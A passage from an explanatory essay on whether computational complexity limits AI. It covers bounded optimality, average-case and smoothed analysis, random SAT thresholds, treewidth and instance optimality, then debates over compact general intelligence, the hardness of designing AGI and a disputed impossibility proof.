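They applied this to a simulated machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. Letters arrive at random intervals, and the machine has to sort or reject each one before the next arrives. It can choose from 40 neural networks that take 1 to 40 seconds to run, and the slower networks are more accurate. At the best rate of about six letters per minute, the bounded-optimal sequence of networks performed about 7% better than the best single network, without extra hardware. A sequence can run a quick network first, so that the machine has an answer ready if the next letter comes early.

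Even after excluding orders that can't help, there are 2^40 possible sequences, or about 1.1 trillion. Russell and Subramanian found the best one by dynamic programming, which takes on the order of 1.3 million steps here. But they assumed a simple formula for the networks' accuracy and considered only programs that run networks in sequence, so the result doesn't show that the best of *all* programs for a machine is easy to find.

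### Allowing for a faster machine

Bounded optimality depends on the details of the machine, so a small hardware change can make a different program optimal. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has it in the worst case if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every n > n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E).

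Here V* is the program's lowest value across all environments of complexity n, and kM is a machine that is k times as fast as M or has k times as much memory. So the program, when run on a machine that is better than M by a fixed factor, must do at least as well in the worst case as any other program does on M.

This makes it possible to build programs that don't depend on a particular deadline. Suppose we have the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8, ... seconds, and run them one after another on a machine four times as fast. In t seconds, the faster machine does as much work as the original does in 4t seconds. On the original machine, the programs for deadlines up to 2^j would take less than 2^(j+1) seconds in total, so by time t the faster machine has finished a program designed for a deadline between t and 2t. That program's answer is at least as good as any the original machine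 could have produced in t seconds. For agents like the one in the mail-sorting example, a machine four times as fast is enough to cope with an unknown deadline, provided the agent receives a signal when it must act.

A large factor k can make the guarantee useless, as the factor of 2^100 did in Levin search. Russell and Subramanian would be happy with such a program "unless k were enormous".

### Who finds the program?

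A bounded-optimal program exists, but the agent's designer has to find it. Das objects that designing an agent is itself intractable for any reasonably complex problem, and that proving a design optimal may be just as hard. The small table for setting n switches is a simple example. An optimal program can store the right setting and use it immediately, but the designer must first solve an NP-hard problem to fill in the table.

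Das nevertheless considers bounded optimality the right goal. A designer has to optimise only once, whereas an agent that optimised everything itself would have to do so for every decision. But this advantage matters only if the designer can finish the optimisation, and nobody can test 2^(2^26) programs. Das therefore recommends using the best program known and testing it on problems as similar as possible to those it will face.

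The designer also has to decide which problems the agent should expect. Das gives the example of an agent that makes 100 predictions and finds out after each whether it was right. Many learning algorithms could do this, but none is clearly best across all domains. If an agent has many tasks, the best overall program may be worse at each of them than a specialised program on the same machine, because it has to divide its memory and time among the tasks.

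Das suggests that human brains may have evolved into optimal or nearly optimal decision-makers for their environments. Some apparent errors of reasoning could then be sensible ways to save effort for other tasks. But evolution can keep improvements that happen to arise without finding the best design, and if finding that design is intractable, it is intractable for evolution too. In 2020, Patricia Rich and colleagues objected that theories which make thinking tractable still have to explain how evolution could have produced such minds in a reasonable time.

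Learning can also take over some of the design work. Russell and Subramanian considered an agent that runs a sequence of decision procedures and has to learn both the procedures and how good they are. Suppose each learned procedure is within ε of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of its quality is within ε_q of the truth. The agent's expected value is then within

ε + 2ε_q

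of the bounded-optimal agent's. If both errors are 0.01, it loses at most 0.03. For some kinds of procedure, the number of training examples required grows only polynomially as the procedures get more complex and the permitted errors shrink. The theorem assumes that the environment doesn't change during learning, and that each decision is a separate problem that doesn't affect later ones. It also limits only the number of examples, and finding the best procedure for those examples may still take a lot of computing.

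Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, uses bounded optimality to study people. Researchers specify a task, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each operation takes. They then calculate which strategy has the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for time and effort, and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise their assumptions. The theory doesn't require people to calculate the best strategy themselves.

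For example, Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that deciding from very few mental samples can be the best use of time. Suppose one of two options is right, and each scenario a person imagines favours the first option with the same probability that the first option is right. If that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and imagining a scenario takes one second and acting takes five, the results are as follows.

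| Scenarios imagined | Chance of choosing correctly | Correct choices per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 67% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 70% | 5.3 |

Even somebody who knew the exact probability would be right only 75% of the time. A person who acts on a single scenario is less accurate than one who imagines three, but makes more correct choices per minute.

The conclusion depends on assumptions about time. If acting takes a minute instead of five seconds, considering three scenarios is better than considering one. Researchers can therefore make many kinds of behaviour look optimal by adjusting such assumptions afterwards, unless they base them on independent measurements. For complex tasks, finding the best strategy may also be as intractable for the researchers as for any other designer.

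## When typical problems are easier than the worst

Most of the hardness results so far concern the worst case, which a delivery company that serves real towns may never encounter. Cook and Mitchell (1997) point out that, since a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT seems unlikely, a "good" algorithm might be one that does well on average, with high probability, or on the inputs people find interesting. To use such a standard, we have to say which inputs an agent is likely to meet.

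### Easy on average

Quicksort sorts a list by picking one item, splitting the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorting both parts the same way. If it always picks the first item, a million items in random order take about 25 million comparisons on average. A million items that are already in order take about 500 billion, because each split removes only one item. But random order is not typical of real lists. Li and Vitanyi (1992) note in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* that the lists people sort are often sorted or nearly sorted already.

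In the 1980s Leonid Levin worked out what it should mean for a problem to be easy on average. It isn't enough for the average running time to be polynomial, as Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, shows with an example from 1995. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on nearly all inputs but 2^n steps on one input in every 2^n. Its average is about n + 1 steps. If we move to a slower kind of machine that squares every running time, the average jumps to about 2^n, although the hard inputs are as rare as before. Levin therefore averaged a small power of the running time T. A problem is easy on average if some algorithm and some ε > 0 satisfy

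E[T(x)^ε] = O(n),

where E is the average over inputs x of size n. With ε = ½, the algorithm in the example passes on both machines.

Under this definition, inputs that take very long to solve must be rare. The number of random samples needed to find one grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the time it takes to solve.

Impagliazzo describes five possible worlds, and nobody has ruled out any of them. In each, Professor Grouse tries to humiliate his pupil Gauss, the future mathematician, with problems whose answers Grouse can later show to the class. The important concept is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse for almost all inputs.

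| World | What is true there | Can Grouse stump Gauss? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Only after a long search for a hard problem |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Yes, but Grouse can't solve the problems either |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Yes |
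| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Yes, and he can agree on an answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

Heuristica may be much worse than Algorithmica for an agent that builds on its own results, though it seems almost as good for practical purposes. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on the time spent finding it. Suppose solving takes twice as long as finding. An agent that spends time T finding a problem then needs 2T to solve it. If the solution leads to a second problem, the agent has spent 3T finding that one, so solving it may take 6T. The tenth problem in the chain may take over 39,000T.

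Impagliazzo's example is designing the smallest circuit for a given task. An algorithm that checks most circuits quickly may not help, because designers care about the smallest circuits, and these might be the rare ones it fails on.

### Random lists of conditions

Random 3-SAT is the standard test of how hard typical NP problems are. Each condition specifies random positions for three randomly chosen switches. *Message passing in random satisfiability problems* explains that a single number, the ratio α of conditions to switches, controls the difficulty.

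Many such lists are easy. *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (Mitchell, Selman and Levesque, 1992) confirmed this in large-scale experiments but also found parameter values that reliably produce hard ones. Programs that set one switch at a time and back up when they violate a condition do the most work at about 4.3 conditions per switch. With far fewer conditions, almost any partial setting can lead to a solution, while with far more, a wrong choice soon violates one and the program can abandon it early. Near the peak, the program often sets many switches before an early wrong choice leads to a violation.

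The peak is close to the ratio at which solutions disappear. A random setting meets each condition with probability 7/8, so a list for n switches has an average of

2^n × (7/8)^(αn)

solutions. This falls below 1 when α exceeds 5.19, so almost no list above that ratio has a solution. The true threshold is lower, because a few lists with very many solutions raise the average. With 100 switches and 427 conditions, the average is about 220,000 solutions, yet roughly half the lists have none.

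Methods from statistical physics put the threshold at about 4.267, a value that *Threshold values of Random K-SAT from the cavity method* conjectures to be exact. Simulations in *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) suggest that it is at most 4.262, though this relies on an unproved assumption. The rigorous bounds given in *Theoretical analysis of optimization problems* (2008) are much further apart, at 3.52 and 4.51.

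A particular list away from the peak can still be hard. Gent and Walsh (1994) found regions where random problems are usually easy but occasionally extraordinarily hard. Problems above the threshold are also easy only in comparison with those at the peak. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that at any fixed ratio above about 5.6, nearly every random list requires an exponentially long proof of unsolvability in the proof system that such programs implicitly use. Raising the ratio only makes the exponent smaller.

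It is also unclear why the lists near the threshold are hard. According to *Targeting Clause Type Distributions* (2026), their solutions form exponentially many small clusters. But solutions also cluster when each condition fixes whether an odd or even number of its switches are on, and a computer can solve those lists quickly with the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. Two kinds of problem can therefore look alike statistically even though only one has a known shortcut.

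### Small changes to the input

Linear programming shows how far practice can differ from the worst case. The constraints of a linear program enclose a region with flat faces, and if there is a best value, at least one corner has it. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the value along the way. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty distorted a cube with d dimensions so that a standard version of the method visits all 2^d corners. With 40 variables, that is over a trillion steps. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the program.

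Several researchers had shown that the method is fast on average over random programs, but real programs don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure between the worst case and the average. An adversary chooses any input x, and chance then changes it slightly. If C(x) is the running time on x, the smoothed complexity is

max_x E_g[C(x + σ‖x‖g)],

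where g is random noise from a bell curve, ‖x‖ measures the size of the numbers in x, and σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 0 this is the worst case, and with a very large σ the noise drowns out the input and leaves an ordinary average.

Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has smoothed complexity polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ. Adding a little noise to every number in an input like the distorted cube therefore almost always makes it easy to solve.

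Their bound was enormous. For d variables and n constraints, it was on the order of σ^(−30) d^55 n^86 steps. With 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, this is 10^428, although such a program has at most about 10^140 corners. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced the bound to the order of

σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4),

or about 10^8 steps in the same example, leaving out a constant factor. They also showed that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on σ.

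The noise itself may be unrealistic. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that in most real programs fewer than 0.1% of the numbers are nonzero, whereas the noise makes them all nonzero. If the noise changes only the nonzero numbers, one common version of the simplex method still takes exponentially many steps on Klee and Minty's cube. Independent noise can also ruin a program. In one well-known test program, random changes of 0.1% to the numbers in a single constraint make the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average.

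Bach and colleagues instead base their assumptions on textbooks, source code and interviews with developers. Commercial programs scale their inputs, tolerate tiny violations of the constraints and sometimes shift the constraints slightly at random. They prove that the method takes polynomial time on average when it has these features. It may therefore be fast partly because of how programmers implement it.

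### Problems with a simple shape

Parameterised complexity uses no probabilities and measures running time in terms of the input's size n and a second number k that describes its structure. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where f can grow arbitrarily fast but c is a constant. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^k × n steps needs about a million, while one that takes n^k steps needs 10^30.

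Exact inference in Bayesian networks, which is NP-hard in general, is a good example. A network of 1,000 yes-or-no variables has 2^1000 possible combinations of values. An algorithm can eliminate the variables one by one instead of going through every combination.

1. Treat two variables as neighbours if one directly influences the other or both directly influence a third.
2. Pick a variable and make a table for all combinations of its values and its neighbours' values.
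3. Add up the entries that differ only in the chosen variable, delete that variable, and make all its former neighbours into neighbours of one another.
4. Repeat until only the variable of interest is left.

The amount of computation depends on the largest table. The treewidth w is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when we eliminate it, if we eliminate the variables in the best possible order. The tables for n variables have at most about n × 2^(w+1) entries in total. If each day's weather depends only on the day before, w is 1, and 1,000 days need about 4,000 entries. The same number of variables needs about 2 million entries with a treewidth of 10, and about 2 × 10^18 with a treewidth of 50.

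Doubling the size of the network at the same treewidth doubles the work, and so does adding just 1 to the treewidth. A square grid with 30 variables on each side has only 900 variables, but its treewidth is 30, so the bound is about 1.9 trillion entries. Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag showed in 2010 that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, no general method is fast on networks with high treewidth when the probabilities can be arbitrary. An agent could still do better if the probabilities themselves have some structure.

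These results give a guarantee for every input with a small k, something average-case results cannot give. But they help an agent only if its problems have a small k.

### A tour of 85,900 cities

A travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities has over 10^386,000 possible tours, and the method of Held and Karp would need more than 2^85,900 steps to solve it. But in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour for a problem of this size and proved it was the shortest. The "cities" were points on a computer chip that a laser had to visit.

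A heuristic program had already found the best tour. Proving that no tour is shorter took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Concorde, the program used for the proof, solves a linear program whose optimum can't exceed the length of the shortest tour. It raises this lower bound by adding constraints that all tours satisfy, and when it can't find any more useful constraints, it splits the problem into cases. Here, the bound eventually reached the length of the known tour.

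*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the claim that complexity theory prevents AI from becoming powerful, mentions this tour as one of several cases where a problem is far easier in practice than the theory suggests. It also describes a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. An agent that can accept a tour slightly longer than the shortest can avoid most of the work of proving optimality.

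Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a problem is. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong later designed maps with only 200 cities that Concorde takes several days to solve, over a million times as long as it takes on an ordinary map of similar size.

### Simple inputs can be the hardest

Li and Vitanyi proved that, under the universal distribution, every algorithm that always finishes has an average running time within a constant factor of its worst-case running time. This distribution favours inputs with short programs, which are simple in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. Simplicity of this kind therefore does not ensure that a world with simple laws mostly produces easy problems.

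The proof is short. Take any algorithm A and consider the following instructions: "run A on all inputs of length n and print the first one that takes the longest". These instructions describe a worst input, and apart from the number n, their length is always the same. The worst input therefore has at least a fixed share 1/c of the total probability of all inputs of length n. If A takes T(n) steps on it, then

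T(n)/c ≤ average running time ≤ T(n).

The universal distribution gives simple inputs higher probability than complex ones. A sorted list is simple, and it is also a worst-case input for Quicksort when the pivot is the first element, so Quicksort's average running time under this distribution grows as n² instead of n log n. Under the same distribution, no algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes polynomial time on average unless P = NP.

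Everitt and colleagues showed that a simplicity prior reduces the number of trials an agent needs, but Li and Vitanyi's theorem implies that this prior speeds up the remaining computation by at most a constant factor.

That factor can be very large. If the instructions take 100 bits, c is about 10^30. For an algorithm that needs 2^n steps in the worst case, the theorem then guarantees an average of at least about one step at n = 100 and about 10^30 steps at n = 200.

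Li and Vitanyi argue that their distribution is a better guide to practice than giving all inputs equal weight, because real inputs tend to come from processes that a computer could simulate. But their distribution counts an input as simple if a short program generates it, however long that program runs. The short program that finds the worst input has to run A on all 2^n inputs, and there is no obvious reason a natural process would do that. The theorem doesn't apply when a fast process generates the inputs. Whether NP problems are easy on average in that case is the question that separates Heuristica from the worlds below it in the table.

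### Problems that people make hard on purpose

Cryptographers need problems that are hard almost every time. A code that is secure only in the worst case would be useless, because eavesdroppers could read most messages. Cryptographers must also create each problem together with its solution, so that the intended recipient can read the message. One-way functions make this possible, because they let cryptographers choose the solution first and compute the problem from it.

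Multiplying two large prime numbers is a widely used candidate. A computer multiplies two 125-digit primes almost instantly, but factoring a 250-digit product of this kind in 2020 took researchers about 2,700 years of processor time. No one has proved that factoring requires exponential time. The best known method for ordinary computers takes a time between polynomial and exponential, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. Impagliazzo noted that confidence in such codes rests only on people's failure to find a good method.

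Some newer codes have a better foundation because they use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that for certain lattice problems, a fast method that works on random instances would also solve every instance of a related problem. The average case of these lattice problems is therefore as hard as the worst case of the related problem, though nobody has proved that this worst case is hard.

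One-way functions would also limit what an agent can learn. They make it possible to build a pseudorandom generator, a short and fast program that expands a small secret number into a long sequence of bits. No polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. An environment could therefore be simple and take little computation to run, yet look random to every efficient agent that doesn't know the secret number. Impagliazzo describes a general method that, if one-way functions don't exist, would learn the behaviour of an unknown program from examples in polynomial time on average.

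### When the worst case is the right measure

An average is misleading if somebody else chooses the problems. An attacker who knows that a website uses the simple version of Quicksort can send it sorted lists until it stops responding. The usual remedy is to pick a random item for each split. Any list of a million different items then takes about 25 million comparisons on average, because the average is now over the algorithm's random choices instead of over possible inputs. No such remedy is known for NP-hard problems in general, and if one existed, it would solve every instance quickly.

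Averages are also not enough when a single failure is unacceptable. A controller that makes 100 decisions per second makes about 3.2 billion a year. If it misses its deadline on one input in a million, it fails more than 3,000 times a year. That may not matter in a video game, but it would in an aircraft. The aircraft's designers need a limit on computing time that holds for every input the controller can receive, or a safe action it can take when time runs out.

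### What would make one algorithm the best?

Instance optimality, the most demanding standard for an algorithm, requires it to be about as fast on every input as any other correct algorithm. Arnon and Grossman (2021) explain in *Min-Entropic Optimality* why no algorithm can meet this standard for a problem that takes more than linear time in the worst case. Another algorithm can store one hard input and its answer. It quickly checks whether each new input matches the stored one, returns the stored answer if it does, and otherwise runs the original algorithm.

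Arnon and Grossman weaken the standard by requiring the inputs to be spread out. The min-entropy of a distribution is k bits if its most likely input has probability 2^(−k). An algorithm A is k-min-entropic optimal if there is a constant α such that, for every distribution D with a min-entropy of at least k and every correct rival B,

E_D[time of A] ≤ α × E_D[time of B],

provided the inputs are long enough. With k = 0, this is instance optimality. With k = n, where n is the input length, only the uniform distribution qualifies, and every problem has an optimal algorithm. In between, the rival may know which inputs are likely, but it can't concentrate on only a few.

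For hard problems, even this weaker standard is difficult to meet. Suppose an algorithm takes 2^50 steps on a large number of 100-bit inputs. Another algorithm could store a million of them with their answers and read through the list in about 100 million steps. It would be around 10 million times faster on the stored inputs and hardly any slower on the rest. Arnon and Grossman prove that the longer a problem takes in the worst case, the more min-entropy is needed for any algorithm to be optimal.

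A rival algorithm doesn't always need a stored list. Suppose the task is to find three numbers that add up to zero among 100 numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. There are 161,700 possible trios, and no algorithm can check all of them early. A rival can start with a trio that the original algorithm reaches late. That trio adds up to zero in about one input list in 2,700, and on those lists the rival finishes almost immediately. Restricting the inputs to such lists reduces the min-entropy only from about 1,097 bits to 1,085. Arnon and Grossman show that, if the general version of this problem is hard enough on average, an algorithm that is optimal for uniformly random inputs stops being optimal after a similarly small change in the distribution.

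They also prove that some problems do have optimal algorithms at intermediate levels of min-entropy, but these problems are contrived, and they don't settle whether any natural problem has such an algorithm.

This doesn't contradict the optimality of Levin search, which is also defined by comparison with every rival. Levin search is slower than a rival by a factor that doubles with each bit of the rival's program, whereas Arnon and Grossman require the same α for all rivals. A program that stores a million answers is so long that Levin's guarantee against it is worthless. Arnon and Grossman also count the time a rival spends reading its list of answers but not the work of preparing the list, which would require solving a million hard problems.

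## What follows for an efficient general algorithm for intelligence

Without further assumptions about which problems an agent will face, theorems like these support neither of the two opposite conclusions people draw from them. One is that a single compact method could learn and solve almost anything worth solving, nearly as well as possible and with reasonable computing resources. The other is that complexity theory rules out such a method, or at least prevents machines from becoming much more capable than people.

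*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presents this as a dilemma for the idea of a universal problem solver. If the tasks are unrestricted, some are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve them all. If we restrict the tasks until some system can solve them all, "universal" only means competent at the tasks we have chosen, and the paper calls the notion empty. That seems too harsh, because "every task that people can do" is also a restriction, and a machine that could do all those tasks would still be quite general.

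### One optimiser or many

In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod compares two hypotheses about how an agent can be good at many things. The compact hypothesis is that some efficient methods work across real-world problems without being made up of narrower ones. The ensemble hypothesis is that general ability comes from many narrow optimisers, together with some way of creating, choosing and combining them. DragonGod doesn't count AIXI as compact, even though it has a short definition.

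If intelligence is compact, as one hypothesis holds, an agent that gets better at predicting one kind of thing gets better at predicting others too. If it is an ensemble, the agent has to learn each field separately, and DragonGod expects progress beyond human ability to be slow and perhaps not worth the money. One reader asked why an AI couldn't learn every field by running in parallel. If mastering a field takes a month, 100 copies could master 100 fields in that month.

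DragonGod's main evidence comes from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but nine-month-olds are better with human faces. However, the visual cortex of people born blind can take over other tasks, such as reading braille. So the same tissue can learn very different skills, and the specialisation of adult brains may result from a fairly general learning process.

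DragonGod also appeals to the no free lunch theorems. He accepts Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet that our world has structure, but thinks structure comes in degrees. The more structure the world has, the more compact the best general method should be. Since human intelligence looks like an ensemble, he suspects the world has too little structure for us to escape the theorems completely.

However, the theorems give no reason to prefer an ensemble. A collection of narrow methods with a rule for choosing among them is itself a search method, so under the theorems' conditions it performs no better or worse than any other. An ensemble can do better only if the problem has structure that indicates which method to use.

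A commenter also questioned the link between structure and compactness, using two imaginary landscapes in which an agent looks for the highest point. One is a single broad hill covered in random bumps. The bumps prevent any method from doing very well, but the best method is simple because it only has to model the hill. The other is a flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes. An agent that knows where the spikes are can do extremely well, but it has to deal with each one separately. So a world can have a lot of usable structure and still reward a collection of special methods.

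The same commenter thought the original contrast left out a third option. An agent could apply one unchanging process to every task, or have a fixed stock of specialised processes and be of little use outside them. It could also have one process that builds specialised ones whenever it meets a new kind of task. Humans seem to be somewhere between the last two. If an agent builds its own specialised processes, improving the process that builds them could help it in every field.

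DragonGod replied that this was roughly what he had meant by an ensemble, because there are too many possible kinds of problem for a fixed stock to be practical. He still expected limited transfer. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 practice games to get good at a new board game. A better building process might reduce that to 100 for each game it learns afterward, without improving its chess.

The third option also makes the question of compactness less important, because a short program can build a large and varied collection of specialists. Levin search is a short program that finds specialised programs, but far too slowly. Nobody has established how quickly a better program could find good specialists for the problems that people actually have.

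### Armstrong's weaker conjecture

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered a similar possibility in 2014 in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He found the no free lunch theorems uninteresting here, since nobody needs an agent that does well in *all* environments. But he wondered whether, in practice, doing well in many domains at once is very hard, and generalists are far weaker than specialists.

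His example rates three abilities (social, spatial and scientific) from 0 to 100. An agent's power is the product of its ratings, which favours balance. Suppose the following agents take equal effort to build.

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful, even though power depends on all three abilities. Combining specialists might not help. Armstrong imagines that combining a social and a spatial specialist gives ratings of only 21, 21 and 5. The resulting power is 2,205, which is less than either specialist had alone.

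These numbers show that the conjecture is coherent, but they are not evidence for it. Armstrong still thought general intelligence was possible, and he listed several ways around the problem, including networks of specialists and a system that is very good at writing specialised programs. A reader similarly suggested that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be one for acquiring skills.

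Much of the discussion concerned how to combine specialists. One reader mentioned the weighted majority algorithm, which takes a weighted vote among many predictors and reduces the weight of those that are wrong. If the algorithm halves a predictor's weight after each mistake, and the best of 1,000 predictors makes 10 mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 48. Armstrong answered that this combines predictors that all address the same question, whereas the hard part is getting, say, a social program and a stock-market program to work together.

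Another objection was that humans specialised in thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution produced any creature designed for them. This suggests that building a generalist and letting it specialise can work well. Armstrong accepted that humans are extremely successful, but thought this might only show that a little understanding and planning achieves a lot.

### How hard is it to find the program?

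Even if an efficient general program exists, finding it may be intractable. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued this in the mid-2010s in *Computation complexity of AGI design*, which she posted under the name Squark. She treats AI design as an optimisation problem in which the designer searches for a program that scores highly on a measure of intelligence similar to Legg and Hutter's, but with limits on time and memory. She conjectures that this search takes time exponential in the program's length.

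If so, a designer starting from scratch would have no hope of finding a program that needs even a few hundred bits. Kosoy expected intelligent programs to have a high *Levin–Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the lowest value of

l(p) + log₂ T(p)

over all programs p that print the program in question. Here l(p) is p's length in bits and T(p) is its running time. Levin search takes about 2 to the power of this number of steps to reach the program.

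She says herself that her reasons are analogies. An AI that solves any problem we give it would be a kind of magic wand, and complexity theorists have often found, or at least suspect, that magic wands don't exist. Also, weighing all hypotheses that a computer can test in T steps takes on the order of T × 2^T steps, and under some assumptions a fast method for NP-complete problems would make this tractable.

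Evolution produced human brains with limited resources, which seems to refute the conjecture. Kosoy replies that this may have been extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe, even an event with a probability of 1 in 2^1000 per planet happens somewhere, and anybody who wonders how intelligence arose lives on a planet where it did. Our existence therefore doesn't show that intelligence was likely to evolve.

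This reply has an implication for timing, because a very improbable step that occurs within some period is about equally likely to occur at any point in it. But the obvious place for the step is between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and modern humans, which would mean that it happened by chance almost as soon as brains were ready for it. Kosoy therefore divides human intelligence into an easy module, which natural selection can improve, and a hard module, which appeared by chance. An early version of the easy module could have worked for a long time with a poor substitute for the hard one. When the hard one appeared, selection quickly adapted the rest.

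She takes the evolution of hands, about 100 million years ago, as a possible start of this waiting period. Earth may have about 600 million years left before trees disappear. A step equally likely to occur at any time in those 700 million years would have a one-in-seven chance of falling within the first 100 million, so the timing isn't very surprising. Kosoy later called her treatment of this kind of luck "unforgivably oversimplified".

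Luck of this sort can explain only what was necessary for us to be here. Readers pointed out that octopuses, dolphins and some birds are also fairly intelligent, though only distantly related to us. Our existence did not depend on octopuses becoming intelligent, so evolution can probably produce much of intelligence without such luck. Another reader added that every human embryo reliably grows a brain from a few tens of thousands of genes, so we could study how this happens and copy it. Kosoy agreed that copying might work, but her conjecture is about designing intelligence without an existing example.

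Readers also objected that exponential growth implies little about any fixed level of intelligence, and that designers don't need the best program of a given length. She accepted both points but still thought design from scratch was probably infeasible. When one reader argued that her analogies would also rule out programs for chess or image recognition, she replied that such programs are narrow.

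Developments since then make that reply less convincing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that have written mathematical proofs and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Language models can do many kinds of work, and their parameters take up trillions of bits. Developers found those parameters by gradual training, without testing anything like 2 to the power of a trillion candidates. A defender of the conjecture could answer that these models learned from human-written text, so they partly copied the hard module. That would save the conjecture, but the conjecture would then have little bearing on what AI developers can achieve, since they have the text.

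### A claimed proof about learning from people

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in a reasonable time. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can obtain as many examples of human behaviour as she has time to use. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) restates the proof and argues that it fails.

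Each example is a pair (s, b) of a situation and a behaviour, drawn from a distribution D. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s contains those suitable in situation s, and n measures the size of the situation. The fraction on the right is A's chance of success if it picked a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) only has to be at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. With two suitable behaviours out of 100, n = 100 and d = 2, a success rate of 2.01% is enough. The engineer can also fail most of the time, as long as her chance of finding such a program isn't negligible.

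According to the theorem, even this is intractable. The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given example inputs labelled yes or no, and promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to determine which is true.

1. Suppose a fast method solves the engineer's problem for every distribution D.
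2. Give it the labelled inputs, treating each input as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. If a perfect program exists, the method has a reasonable chance of finding one that beats coin tossing, and we can repeat the attempt until it does.
4. If no short program beats coin tossing, the method can't find one.
5. Test the programs it finds on new examples. To tell a success rate of 51% from one of 50%, about 40,000 are usually enough.

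So the fast method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that learning problems of this kind are NP-hard, and most complexity theorists believe that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even if it makes random choices.

Guerzhoy objects that the informal account uses D to describe how people behave, while the proof allows D to be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method might work well on human behaviour but fail on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case we can't conclude anything from step 2. If the method has to work for every D, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which Leslie Valiant had already pointed out in 1984.

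To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection. The proof works just as well, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs years ago. It would even imply that nobody can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Someone predicting a chess player's moves can rule out all illegal ones, and photographs also have regularities. Learning methods favour some patterns over others, and a method that suits the data can succeed where a search without such preferences would take far too long. Guerzhoy compares ignoring such structure to calling a particular list of conditions intractable because SAT is NP-complete. If each condition in the list involves only two true-or-false variables, a polynomial-time method can solve it.

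One could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow instructions for encrypting a message, for example, and nobody could learn to predict the result without the secret key. But Guerzhoy doubts that failing to predict the result would be an interesting failure, since no person could predict it either. People also need pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier task.

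Guerzhoy's objections leave open whether learning human behaviour is tractable. They also imply that a valid proof of intractability would have to define human-like behaviour in precise mathematical terms and then show that the structure of that behaviour doesn't make learning it tractable.

### Can small advantages matter?

Another argument is that powerful AI is possible but complexity will keep its advantages small. The technology writer Ramez Naam suggested that if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows as n², a machine twice as intelligent as its human designers could design only a machine √2 ≈ 1.41 times as intelligent as those humans. The new machine would be about 70% as intelligent as the one that designed it, so each generation would be weaker than the last.

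Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could copy itself and get 100%. He also reconstructs the general argument, which needs all of the following premises.

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
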